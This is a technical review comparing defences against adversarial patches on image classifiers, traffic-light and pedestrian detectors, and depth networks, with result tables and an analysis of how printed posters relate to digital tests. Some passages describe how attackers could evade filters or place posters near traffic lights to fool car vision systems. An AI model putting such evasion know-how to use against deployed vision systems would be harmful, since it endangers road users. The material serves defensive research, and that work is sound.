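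The versions of MAT that need less computation look attractive for a team with limited computing power. By the earlier estimate, full MAT needs 23 units of computation per picture. The version with K = 1 needs 11, about half as many, but loses eight points. The version with one draw needs five fewer units than full MAT and loses five points.

None of these changes removes the collection of meta-patches itself. In Metzen and colleagues' learning curves, more meta-patches consistently led to better accuracy against the transfer attack. UAT differs from MAT in all these parts at once, so the jump from 0.09 to 0.53 has no single cause. Using one gradient step or full replacement alone lowered accuracy only slightly, so the main causes are most likely the large collection and its starting pictures.

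The reasoning behind the fixed target classes also suggests a gap in the tests. If the loss has at least one peak for every class, a thorough attacker would run a separate search for each of the 200 classes. But S-PGD, as Metzen and colleagues define it, only pushes the model away from the correct label, and the gradient determines which wrong class the search moves toward. Data starts partly make up for this, because a search that begins from a picture of an orange is already close to the "orange" peak. The search also uses the ordinary loss, without the cap that Mummadi and colleagues introduced. A targeted search with a capped loss might therefore bring MAT below 0.53, though the results give no sign of a collapse.

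### Other patch sizes and changes to the whole picture

When Metzen and colleagues varied the patch size, MAT did better than the other methods at every size below 40 by 40 pixels. A 40 by 40 patch covers 39% of the picture, so this range includes any patch an attacker could plausibly place in a scene. Metzen and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the models for each size. If they did not, the result also means MAT's robustness extends to patches larger than those used in training.

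A repeat of the experiment used faint universal changes to the whole picture instead of patches, with each colour value changed by at most 20 out of 255. The closest physical equivalent is a translucent sticker on the camera lens, like the one by Li and colleagues. MAT stored a thousand of these perturbations. SAT is missing from the results because no stable settings were found for it.

| Training | Clean | Random starts | Transfer | Worst |
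|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| UAT | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MAT | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Against faint changes to every pixel, MAT is again the most robust, but it loses seven points of clean accuracy, whereas it gained four in the patch experiment. The older methods lose about as much, so the loss seems to come from the kind of attack and not from MAT. Changing every pixel can disturb fine texture anywhere in the picture, so a model that has to withstand this attack can no longer rely on that texture, while a patch leaves the rest of the picture intact. MAT's good clean accuracy in the patch experiment should therefore not be taken as a general property of the method.

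The stored perturbations started from random values in this experiment, yet MAT still scored 0.42 against each of random starts, data starts and the low-frequency attack. Random starting values did much more harm with patches, probably because even small steps can cross the narrow range allowed for a faint perturbation.

### Traffic lights

For the detector, Metzen and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a one-stage detector from 2018, from scratch on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset. The 64 by 64 pixel patch covered 0.45% of the frame. S-PGD ran for 4,000 steps on batches of four images. The researchers searched over four step sizes, random and data-based starting patches, several cutoffs for the low-frequency filter, and three losses: the ordinary training loss, the same loss without the objectness term, and a version that ignored false detections to focus the attack on hiding lights.

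The table gives the lowest recall that any attack reached and the mAP for each kind of attack.

| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, random starts | mAP, data starts | mAP, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| UAT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| MAT, default | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
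| MAT, data starts | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MAT, K = 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| MAT, K = 1 and P = 1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The worst-case mAP was 0.09 for the standard detector, 0.26 for UAT, 0.35 for default MAT and 0.38 for MAT with meta-patches initialised from pieces of training images. Attacks that start from random patches are misleading here too, because all five hardened detectors scored between 0.38 and 0.40 against them. Only the other attacks distinguished good defences from poor ones.

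The clean recall of 0.40 that Metzen and colleagues list for MAT with K = 1 in their short summary of the results is most likely a misprint. The summary gives a recall under attack of 0.43, which would mean the patch helped the detector find lights. The detailed results in the appendix, which the table above follows, give a clean recall of 0.46 and agree with the summary everywhere else.

The version with one meta-patch and one step did worse than UAT, at 0.17 against 0.26, although it is the version of MAT closest to UAT. One possible cause is that MAT draws step sizes at random. A few unsuitable values do little harm among ten patches, but a single patch depends on one draw, and many of the possible values barely change the patch. Metzen and colleagues conclude from these results that all parts of MAT are essential. For the detector, though, they varied only the starting colours and the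 number of steps, and changed the number of patches only together with the steps. They mention no repeated runs, so a difference like that between 0.35 and 0.38 could be chance.

### Why the remaining failures are false detections

Under attack, the recall of the hardened detectors fell by only two or three points, but the mAP of UAT fell by 15 points. Missed lights cannot explain such a drop, so nearly all of it must come from false detections on or near the patch. The example pictures fit this explanation, since the patches often caused confident false detections that looked like traffic lights. Metzen and colleagues write that these would not fool a human.

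A plausible reason why hiding is easier to prevent is that the patch never covers a light, so it has to influence the detector's result from some distance away. Training can teach the detector to give less weight to distant surroundings, which it does not need much to recognise a light. To create a false light, the patch only has to look like one at its own location. A detector that ignored everything resembling a light would also miss real lights, so training has to teach it a finer distinction between patches and real lights.

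The low-frequency results support the same conclusion. With fine detail filtered out, the attack lowered mAP more for most of the hardened detectors but lowered recall less for the standard one. The small traffic lights in this dataset are mostly a few coarse blobs of colour, which the filter preserves.

MAT with data starts resisted these patches best, perhaps because its meta-patches were pieces of real street scenes from the beginning. Its detector made no false detections in the examples shown. S-PGD runs with different starts and filters all ended in a similar red and cyan pattern, which had little effect on the detector. Metzen and colleagues also found that the patches stopped changing fairly early, which makes it less likely that longer runs would have made them stronger. A search with another loss could still reach a different maximum.

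The hiding result is less impressive than it looks because there was little damage for the training to repair. Even on the undefended detector, the best patch only lowered recall from 0.47 to 0.37, and only with suitable settings. A stronger hiding attack would be a better test.

### Why plain adversarial training failed and DOA succeeded

On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with patches fitted to each image scored 0.06. DOA, a method of the same kind, did far better on road signs. Metzen and colleagues did not test DOA, so any explanation for the gap has to come from the differences between the two experiments.

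The two methods differed most in their training attacks. Plain adversarial training used the weak five-step patches already described, while the best DOA run searched for the most damaging position and then took 30 steps. DOA also had an easier task, with 16 classes instead of 200 and an attack that covered about a third as much of the picture.

The tests were also unequal, because Wu and colleagues attacked DOA with a much shorter search for universal patches. Metzen and colleagues note that it is unclear how robust DOA is to attacks as strong as theirs. In their own tests, the same adversarially trained classifier scored 0.23 against Patch-RS and 0.06 against S-PGD, so some of DOA's advantage could disappear under a stronger attack. The weak training attack is probably a larger factor in that advantage, as the success of Rao and colleagues with 25-step patches suggests. Neither paper tested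 DOA with large patches on Tiny ImageNet against the full set of S-PGD attacks, which would settle the question.

### Limits of the detector test

The detector test was easier than the classifier test. It left out Patch-RS and the transfer attack, which found the strongest patches against three of the reduced versions of MAT on Tiny ImageNet. Each S-PGD run processed 16,000 pictures, a tenth as many as in the classifier test. The detector test also did not compare MAT with adversarial training or SAT.

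The tests used a lenient rule, counting a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover) was above 0.1. For an average light of 11 by 23 pixels, a box of the right size could be almost 9 pixels off to the side and still count. With the common threshold of 0.5, the limit would be under 4 pixels. The tests would therefore miss a patch that shifts boxes without removing them. The lenient rule makes sense for tiny objects, but the detector was weak even with it. With no patch present, it found fewer than half of the lights, averaged over the classes, at the chosen confidence threshold.

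Metzen and colleagues considered only attacks that do not touch the target, so the training never included a sticker on a traffic light's housing. None of the attacks aimed at a particular change of colour, such as red to green. Misclassifying a light would still have lowered the recall for its true class, so a large effect of this kind would have been visible, but a search designed to cause colour changes might find stronger attacks.

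These results cover one detector and one dataset. Metzen and colleagues changed only the patches' position in the frame, not their rotation or scale, and did not print any. They still expect physical attacks to be considerably more difficult against models trained with MAT.

A brief search found no later independent tests of MAT-trained models. The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues largely repeats the original paper's abstract, including the improvement on traffic lights, and adds no new measurements. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the public code covers only the Tiny ImageNet experiments and last changed in January 2021. Anyone who wants to repeat the traffic-light test would have to rebuild the detector training from the paper's description.

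## Other defences against patches and how they compare

MAT changes only how the detector is trained, so the detector runs as fast as an unprotected one. But MAT can't guarantee how strong a patch the detector will withstand, and its protection may not extend to kinds of patches left out of training. Most other defences need extra computation on every frame, either to protect a detector without retraining it or to provide a mathematical guarantee.

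| Approach | Main assumption | Extra work per frame | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against patches, as in MAT | Training patches are as strong as the attacker's | None | A patch of a kind that training missed |
| Finding and removing the patch | Patches differ measurably from ordinary scenery | A filter or a second model | A patch made to pass the filter, or the loss of a real object |
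| Probing the image for a patch | A hidden object leaves weak traces in the detector's scores | A second pass | An alarm without a corrected picture |
| Certified masking | One patch of limited size | Dozens to hundreds of passes | Objects that are too small or that the masks cover |

### Patch sets computed in advance

A team that finds MAT too complicated can train on a fixed set of precomputed patches instead. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) present Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), a faster way to make such a set. The usual method goes through all of the attacker's images in every epoch and produces a single patch. This took 49.40 hours on one graphics card for a patch against the detector YOLOv5, using 23,453 photographs from MS-COCO.

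IPG optimises the patch on a small sample of photographs for 200 epochs, then draws a new sample, resets the learning rate and continues updating the patch. It draws each sample with a Poisson sampler, which includes or excludes each photograph independently. For a target of 550 photographs, each has a 2.3% chance of inclusion, so the sample size varies by a couple of dozen between draws. Lee and colleagues expect this variation to keep the patches from depending on a particular batch, but they do not compare the sampler with ordinary random sampling.

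IPG made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each, about eleven times faster than the slow method. Their average attack success rate was 0.600, compared with 0.669 for the slow method's patch. With samples of 250 photographs, making 25 patches took 52.25 hours, and their success rate was still 0.579.

The success rates overstate the patches' strength because they count every object the detector misses, including those it would have missed without a patch. In a later comparison, IPG patches scored 0.621 and a patch of random noise 0.525. Much of the damage evidently comes from covering part of the image.

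To test adversarial training, Lee and colleagues pasted 50 IPG patches into training photographs and mixed these with an equal number of clean ones. On clean images, mAP barely changed, going from 0.470 to 0.468, while precision fell from 0.744 to 0.709 and recall rose from 0.596 to 0.608. The success rate of the patches used in training dropped from 0.621 to 0.162. But when Lee and colleagues ran the attack again on the hardened detector, the new patches reached 0.588, about three percentage points below the rate before training.

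Even the good result on the training patches is doubtful. The hardened detector scored an mAP of 0.755 on images with those patches, far above its 0.468 on clean images. A patch should not make detection easier, so the test probably reused training images.

The detector had learned to ignore 50 particular patterns, the same overfitting seen with earlier precomputed sets. MAT avoids this by changing its patches along with the weights. Metzen and colleagues computed their test patches against the finished models, as in the harder of the two IPG tests, and MAT kept most of its accuracy. The two experiments used different models and datasets, but a gap in results this large probably reflects the methods.

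### Patch training for newer detectors

Metzen and colleagues tested MAT on YOLOv3 with patches that never touched a traffic light. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained newer detectors against patches placed on the objects being detected. One of those detectors, DN-DETR, is a transformer, a network in which every part of the picture can directly influence every other part.

PBCAT places a square patch at a random position on an object, divides it into 64 smaller squares, and keeps the 32 where the gradient is largest. It also changes every pixel of the picture by up to 4 out of 255. To save computation, it uses each batch of pictures eight times in a row and computes the gradients for the weights and the attack in the same backward pass.

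The detectors were trained on MS-COCO and tested on pedestrian photographs with AdvPatch, which Li and colleagues computed separately against each trained detector. The table gives average precision for people.

| Detector | Standard training | Training on faint whole-image changes | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| DN-DETR | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

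Patch training therefore also works on a transformer, which needed it most. PBCAT also helped against patterned clothing, which was not part of the training. Against two such attacks, DN-DETR's score rose from almost zero to 0.17 and 0.57. On Faster R-CNN, average precision on clean pedestrian photographs fell slightly, from 0.962 to 0.954.

Training Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, without the faint changes or the selection of small squares, gave 0.35, slightly worse than standard training. The patches were probably too weak, as the five-step patches were in the Tiny ImageNet tests, which would explain why this training failed although DOA succeeded. PBCAT's training patches could shift each colour value by at most 64 out of 255, while AdvPatch may use any colour.

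Li and colleagues did not run MAT, which they thought required too much computation for detectors. They estimated that MAT would need several passes per object, whereas PBCAT needs one per image. Their estimate assumes a separate search for each object. Metzen and colleagues placed one patch per frame, and even with several patches, a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. MAT would still need more computation than PBCAT, but the difference is probably smaller than estimated.

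PBCAT also takes a lot of computation. Training DN-DETR with it took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 32 hours for training on whole-image changes. The method starts from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. No such network existed for the YOLO series, so Li and colleagues left YOLO out.

### Patch training for depth estimation

Some cars use a network to estimate the depth of every pixel in a single camera picture. A patch on the back of a vehicle can make it seem farther away than it is. Training against such a patch is difficult because many depth networks learn without measured distances. Instead, they use their own depth estimates to rearrange the pixels of one video frame into the view of a neighbouring frame. Wrong depths distort the rebuilt frame, so training adjusts the weights until it matches the real one.

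Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, built the attack into this procedure:

1. They paste a picture of a car, as though printed on a flat board, into two neighbouring street frames with the correct geometry for each.
2. In one frame, they change up to a tenth of the board's pixels by any amount, so that the network places the car as far away as possible. The search averages over street scenes, distances of 5 to 10 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees.
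3. The network estimates depth from the attacked frame, and the program uses this estimate to rebuild the frame from its clean neighbour.
4. Training updates the weights to make the rebuilt frame match the original without the attack.

In the tests, the board stood 5 to 30 metres away. Cheng and colleagues measured how far the attack shifted the estimated distance compared with the clean scene. For Monodepth2, a widely used depth network, changing a tenth of the pixels shifted the estimate by 6.08 metres on average before training and 0.25 metres afterwards. A patch over the middle tenth of the board shifted it by 2.71 metres before training and 0.39 metres afterwards. The ordinary error on clean pictures rose only from 2.13 to 2.16 metres.

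A more conventional baseline used the original network's own depth estimates as the correct answers. Under the same attack on a tenth of the pixels, it reduced the error to 0.94 metres when trained on that kind of attack and to 1.18 metres when trained on faint changes to every pixel. The choice of training attack mattered much less against an actual patch. Cheng and colleagues' own procedure left an error of 0.40 metres against the patch when it used faint changes in training, compared with 0.39 metres when it used strong ones.

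The method is closer to MAT than most image-specific training is, because each attack has to work across many scenes. But it depends on the picture of one object and keeps no collection of patches. Cheng and colleagues also filmed a moving car with a printed patch on its rear. The patch left a hole in the original network's depth map but not in the hardened network's, though they give no measurements for this test. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) extends the training to any method that estimates depth from one camera.

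### Finding and removing the patch

A carmaker that cannot retrain its detector can try to clean the image before the detector processes it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, using 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They computed 94 patches with full access to the detectors, but not to the defences, and pasted them into pedestrian and everyday photographs to make 94,000 test images.

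Nine of the defences look for the patch. SAC and PAD mark its outline, and Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard detect it like any other object. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas of unusually high randomness, and Zmask for unusually strong responses inside the network. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like, to find regions that do not fit. The other two are certified defences.

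The table shows the average precision for people under hiding attacks. The first column averages this score over all detectors, and the second gives the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Average | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | – | – |
| NutNet | 0.77 | 0.56 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 0.76 | 0.41 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.46 s |
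| LGS | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.63 | 0.27 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 0.61 | 0.21 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 0.59 | 0.19 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 0.56 | 0.12 | 12 s |

The best three defences perform about equally on average, but they differ greatly in speed. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre while NutNet processes one image and more than 400 metres while PAD does. A camera recording at 30 frames per second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds, so even SAC would fall behind on the hardware used in the benchmark.

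Zheng and colleagues also found that how precisely a defence locates the patch is a poor predictor of how well it protects. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose outlines were only average.

A physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 frames taken with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. As distance increased, the attacks weakened and average precision rose from about 0.60 to 0.85. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where scores were 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many of the others because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them. LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches well.

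The ranking for printed patches is based on only 18 frames per patch across all those conditions. The range of distances is also short for driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers 9 metres in about two thirds of a second. The car also sees most of the relevant pedestrians and signs nearly head-on, where the defences were weakest.

None of the eleven defences trains a detector to recognise objects despite a patch. Ad-YOLO trains on patches, but to detect the patches themselves. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a detector trained with MAT or PBCAT would match NutNet without extra processing per frame, or how well it would do against the printed patches.

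Filters that learn from examples also depend on which patches they were trained on. Zheng and colleagues included two attacks that make patches resemble ordinary pictures, such as dogs. These patches were weaker, leaving the undefended detectors at 0.73 and 0.71, but the defences recovered little. SAC gained nothing, and even PAD gained only 10 and 13 points. Retraining on the benchmark's own patches helped some defences much more than others against new patches. Against a patch design outside that collection, SAC rose from 0.04 to 0.71, but Ad-YOLO rose only from 0.18 to 0.22.

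Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same dependence more directly. They trained simple classifiers to decide whether a picture contains a patch, using one of ten patches in each training run. The best combination classified about 99% of pictures correctly when the test used the same patch. With the other nine patches, the best result was 80% on MS-COCO and 77% on ImageNet. Adding image noise, such as random speckles, lowered these to about 74% and 71%.

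Adding Gaussian noise to patched pictures also lowered scores further. The classifier ResNet-18 labelled 76% of clean pictures correctly, 30% with a patch, and 3% with a patch and noise. The detector YOLOv8's mAP fell from 0.37 on clean pictures to 0.33 with a patch and 0.16 with both. Kumar and Agarwal give no scores for noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from combining the two. Nobody has published a test of a MAT-trained model on patches and noise together, although cameras produce plenty of noise at night.

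### Attackers who know the defence

The patches in the main benchmark were designed against the detector alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the patch against both. This is the fairer test, since anyone can download the code of a published filter.

LGS is easy to evade because it searches for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the attacker only has to add a smoothness term to the patch's loss. Attackers already do this with the total variation penalty, which weakens the patch only slightly. Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was also easy to evade. Jedi and Zmask were harder to evade because a patch that avoids high randomness, or strong responses inside the network, also loses much of its effect.

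PAD resisted because it relies on a large segmentation model that is hard to optimise through, and DIFFender resisted because it contains randomness that disturbs the search. Most of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke relied on masked gradients in a similar way, so a better search might break PAD and DIFFender too.

Li and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks on several of the same filters, all protecting Faster R-CNN. The table lists their AdvPatch results beside the benchmark's averages for patches made without taking the defence into account.

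| Protection for Faster R-CNN | Patches that ignore the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | Adaptive AdvPatch (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| SAC | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Jedi | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| LGS | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| NAPGuard | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| PBCAT | not tested | 0.78 |

The two columns come from different pictures and attacks, so only the rankings are comparable. NAPGuard and LGS lead the first column but rank much lower in the second, where LGS does worse than no defence. Against adversarial clothing, every filter that Li and colleagues tested scored 0.06 or less, while PBCAT scored 0.60 and 0.56. A hardened detector has no separate filter for an attacker to get around, so the ordinary white-box attack is already adaptive, as were the attacks that Metzen and colleagues ran on MAT.

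*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses randomness more deliberately. Its defence leaves the detector unchanged and looks for boxes whose scores are too low to report but still above about 0.05, because such a box may belong to an object that a patch is hiding. It then pastes a small test object, called a canary, near the box and runs the detector again. The canary, for example a zebra, has been optimised to be fragile, and if the detector misses it, the defence raises an alarm. A second kind of pattern, the woodpecker, undoes the patch's damage, and the defence raises an alarm if a new person then appears in the detector's output.

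Both checks take about 0.1 seconds per image. The program randomly varies the test object and its position to make adaptive attacks harder. In tests on 688 pictures, attackers who knew the method could not completely bypass it, even when it used only two limited forms of randomness.

Two weaknesses remain. The program treats a picture as harmless if it finds no weak detections, so a patch that pushed every score below 0.05 would pass, though Feng and colleagues argue that a small patch cannot erase an object that thoroughly. Also, an alarm only signals that something is wrong, so if the patch sits beside a traffic light, the car still has to find out the light's colour in some other way.

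### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change a particular result, however the attacker computes the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives such a proof for hiding attacks on detectors. The proof covers a single patch of a given size, for example a square with 1% of the image's pixels at any position. It guarantees that the output will include a box with the correct class that covers at least a set share of the object.

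ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side at a time and runs an ordinary detector on the other. If a line misses the patch, one of its sides contains no pixels from the attacker. If the detector finds the object on that side, the attacker cannot prevent the detection.

The difficulty is combining the results, because the detector finds the same object in many half-pictures. ObjectSeeker drops a box from a half-picture if a box from the full picture covers more than a share τ of it. The attacker may control the full picture, so the proof has to hold for any box found there. A box b from a clean half protects the object with true box g if

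$$\frac{\tau\,|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|} > T$$

where |b| is the area of the box, |b ∖ g| is the part of it outside the true box, and T is the share of the object that the result must cover. Suppose a pedestrian's true box has 1,000 pixels, the box from the clean half has 600, of which 50 lie outside the true box, and τ is 0.6. A box that displaces it must cover more than 360 of its pixels. At most 50 of those lie outside the pedestrian, so more than 310 lie inside, and the result always covers over 31% of the pedestrian.

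To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues repeat this check for every position the patch could take. Certified recall is the share of objects that pass. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, certified about 30% of the objects in one common dataset and 10% in another, even for a 1% patch far from the object. ObjectSeeker raised certified recall by 10 to 40 percentage points and lowered clean performance by about 1%.

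ObjectSeeker's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With Zheng and colleagues' setting of 30 lines in each direction, it runs the detector 121 times, on 120 half-pictures and the full picture. If the runs take 10 milliseconds each and happen one after another, the total is 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. In the benchmark's test with one patch from T-SEA, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's average precision from 0.32 to 0.69, while NutNet reached 0.87 in far less time. NutNet's score holds only for the patches in the test, but ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers every patch of the stated size.

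Small objects near a patch are hard to protect. On the 1280 by 704 frames of the traffic-light dataset, 30 vertical lines would be 42 pixels apart. If the attacker puts a patch beside a light at the same height, only a vertical line between them can remove the patch and keep the whole light. If the gap is narrower than 42 pixels, it may contain no line. The 64 by 64 patch that Metzen and colleagues used covers well under 1% of the frame, so it fits within the size limit.

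The guarantee also does not cover false detections, which caused nearly all the remaining damage in the MAT detector tests. An attacker could still add a false green light next to a certified red one.

The standard certified method for classifiers is PatchCleanser, which Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. It uses 36 square masks, placed so that any patch of up to 2.4% of the picture fits inside at least one of them. The classifier labels the picture under each mask in turn. If all 36 labels agree, the shared label must be the one it gave when the patch was hidden.

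If some labels disagree, PatchCleanser applies a series of second masks to each masked picture whose label differs from the majority. A correct label from the mask that hides the patch stays the same under every second mask, while a wrong label changes when a second mask hides the patch. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks.

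With normally trained classifiers, this defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. For one of the two classifiers, none of the 651 speed-limit signs were certified. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of these masks over them, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence running, the better classifier was 93.7% accurate on clean signs, compared with 99.2% for a normally trained one without a defence.

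With PatchCleanser, the better classifier reached 85.7% accuracy against patches computed for each picture. Those patches were computed against the classifier alone, so an attacker who adapted to PatchCleanser could do more damage, though accuracy cannot fall below the certified 60.0% for patches within the limit. All the patches were digital, and each classifier was trained only once. CutMix, which also hides part of each training picture, gave no protection in the MAT experiments. PatchCleanser's masks remove the patch at run time, so the classifier only has to cope with a missing region.

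The limit of one patch matters on the road. Eykholt and colleagues put several separate stickers on a stop sign, and no single mask of this size would cover them all. Zheng and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker's computation also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

Recent work mostly tries to reduce the computation or extend the guarantee to more cases. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that give one picture several labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees only a warning whenever a patch does harm, so it can certify some pictures that the model misclassifies.

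PatchCleanser's check also needs a clean picture and its correct label, and a car on the road has neither. Certified accuracy therefore measures how the model does on a test set, and the car cannot use it to decide whether to trust the sign in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem by certifying pictures taken after deployment, which may already contain a patch.

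## From the digital test to the printed patch

Metzen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested their defences only digitally because they held that a digital attacker is stronger than one who has to print the patch. This is true under certain conditions, but the traffic-light test of MAT meets only some of them.

### Why a digital attacker should be stronger

A detector receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and a printed patch on the street affects one region of that grid. A digital attacker can set the pixels in that region to any values, including those a camera would record from a printed patch. A printed attack is more limited because ink cannot reproduce every colour and the attacker cannot control the weather or the car's position.

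In the notation of the earlier sections, let g(p, c) be the pixels that the camera records from a poster p under conditions c, meaning a certain distance, angle and light. If these pixels always form a patch in the allowed set S, then for any fixed conditions

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[L\big(\theta, F(x,g(p,c),r), y\big)\right] \;\le\; \max_{\xi\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,r}\left[L\big(\theta, F(x,\xi,r), y\big)\right]$$

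The right side does not depend on c, so it also limits the poster's average effect over all conditions. If training has made the right side small, no poster can do much damage on average.

The inequality applies only to posters that the digital test allowed. The photographed poster must have the same size and shape as the digital patch, appear where the test placed the patch, and be the only one in the frame. The rest of the picture must also stay the same, because F changes nothing outside the patch.

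The light on the poster must also be unrelated to the scene around it. Suppose half of all scenes are sunny and half overcast. Pattern A causes a loss of 2 in sunny scenes and 0 in overcast ones, and pattern B does the reverse. As a digital patch, either pattern causes an average loss of 1. A poster that looks like A in sunshine and like B under clouds causes an average loss of 2. Such a poster would be hard to design, so the effect is probably small.

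A larger problem is that Metzen and colleagues averaged the damage over the whole test set, with the patch at random positions, while an attacker chooses where to hang a real poster. A patch that does little damage on average could still work at one junction, directly under one light. The attacker can also photograph that junction and optimise the poster for it, which makes the attack more like an image-specific one.

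The right side is also a maximum over all patches, but a test can measure only the worst patch its searches found. The traffic-light test left out Patch-RS and the transfer attack, so it may have missed a stronger patch.

### An 80 cm poster seen from an approaching car

In a simple camera model, an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears f·W/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a frame 1,280 pixels wide has a field of view of about 65 degrees. With the same focal length, a poster 80 cm wide is 64 pixels wide at 12.5 m, the size of the patch in the MAT test, and covers 0.45% of the frame. At 7 m it is about 114 pixels wide and covers 1.45%.

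The table adds a traffic light 30 cm wide and assumes that the poster stands 4 m to the side of the camera's line of sight.

| Distance | Width of the poster | Share of the frame | Width of the light | Poster's distance from the centre of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 16 pixels | 0.03% | 6 pixels | 80 pixels |
| 27 m | 30 pixels | 0.10% | 11 pixels | 148 pixels |
| 12.5 m | 64 pixels | 0.45% | 24 pixels | 320 pixels |
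| 7 m | 114 pixels | 1.45% | 43 pixels | 571 pixels |

The digital patch matches this poster at only one distance. Farther away, the poster looks smaller than the patch used in training, which probably favours the defender. At 27 m the light is 11 pixels wide, the average in the Bosch dataset, and a poster would have to be 1.7 m wide to match the patch's 64 pixels. For a typical light in the dataset, the digital patch was therefore larger than a plausible poster.

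At distances under 12.5 m, the poster appears larger in the image than any patch the detector trained on. At 7 m it fills about 39,000 colour values, compared with 12,288 for the training patch, so the attacker has about three times as many to work with. Metzen and colleagues varied the patch size only for the Tiny ImageNet classifier, not for the detector. A car covers the stretch from 12.5 to 7 m in 0.4 seconds at 50 km/h, but takes two seconds if it is rolling towards a red light at 10 km/h.

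At close range, the poster can also appear farther to the side than any patch in the MAT test, where the patch's centre was never more than 512 pixels to the side of the frame's centre. The poster in the example passes that limit at 7.8 m and starts to leave the frame just under 7 m. If it is turned 45 degrees away from the camera, it appears only about 45 pixels wide but still 64 tall at 12.5 m, whereas Metzen and colleagues pasted only upright squares. An attacker can also hang a second poster on the other side of the road, while the test used one patch per frame.

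A large bright poster may also make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the whole picture, including the traffic light. In the digital test, no patch could change the light's pixels.

MAT could include much of this in training, since the function F can also draw a random size, tilt and brightness for each patch. The detector would then have to withstand a much wider range of patches, and Metzen and colleagues did not test how much that would reduce robustness or clean performance.

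### What the printer and the camera take away

Printing and photographing a patch usually weaken it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, while the same patches lowered it only to 0.90 when printed. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. Pixel values also varied noticeably over short intervals, even in a controlled room.

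Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, looked for the causes by reproducing each physical change digitally. Their main patch attacks YOLOv3, the detector type used in the MAT test, and is meant to suppress detections without touching the objects. They printed it on plain paper, placed it in an indoor scene with a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and a few other things, and filmed it with a webcam.

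Changes in geometry affected the digital and printed patches similarly, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. Both still worked when rotated up to 40 degrees around two axes but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. Larger patches suppressed more detections. The digital patch lost its effect on the tennis racket when the patch's edge was more than about 400 pixels away. In the MAT test, random placement often put the patch far from any light. A poster directly under a light could therefore hide it more effectively than the patches in that test did.

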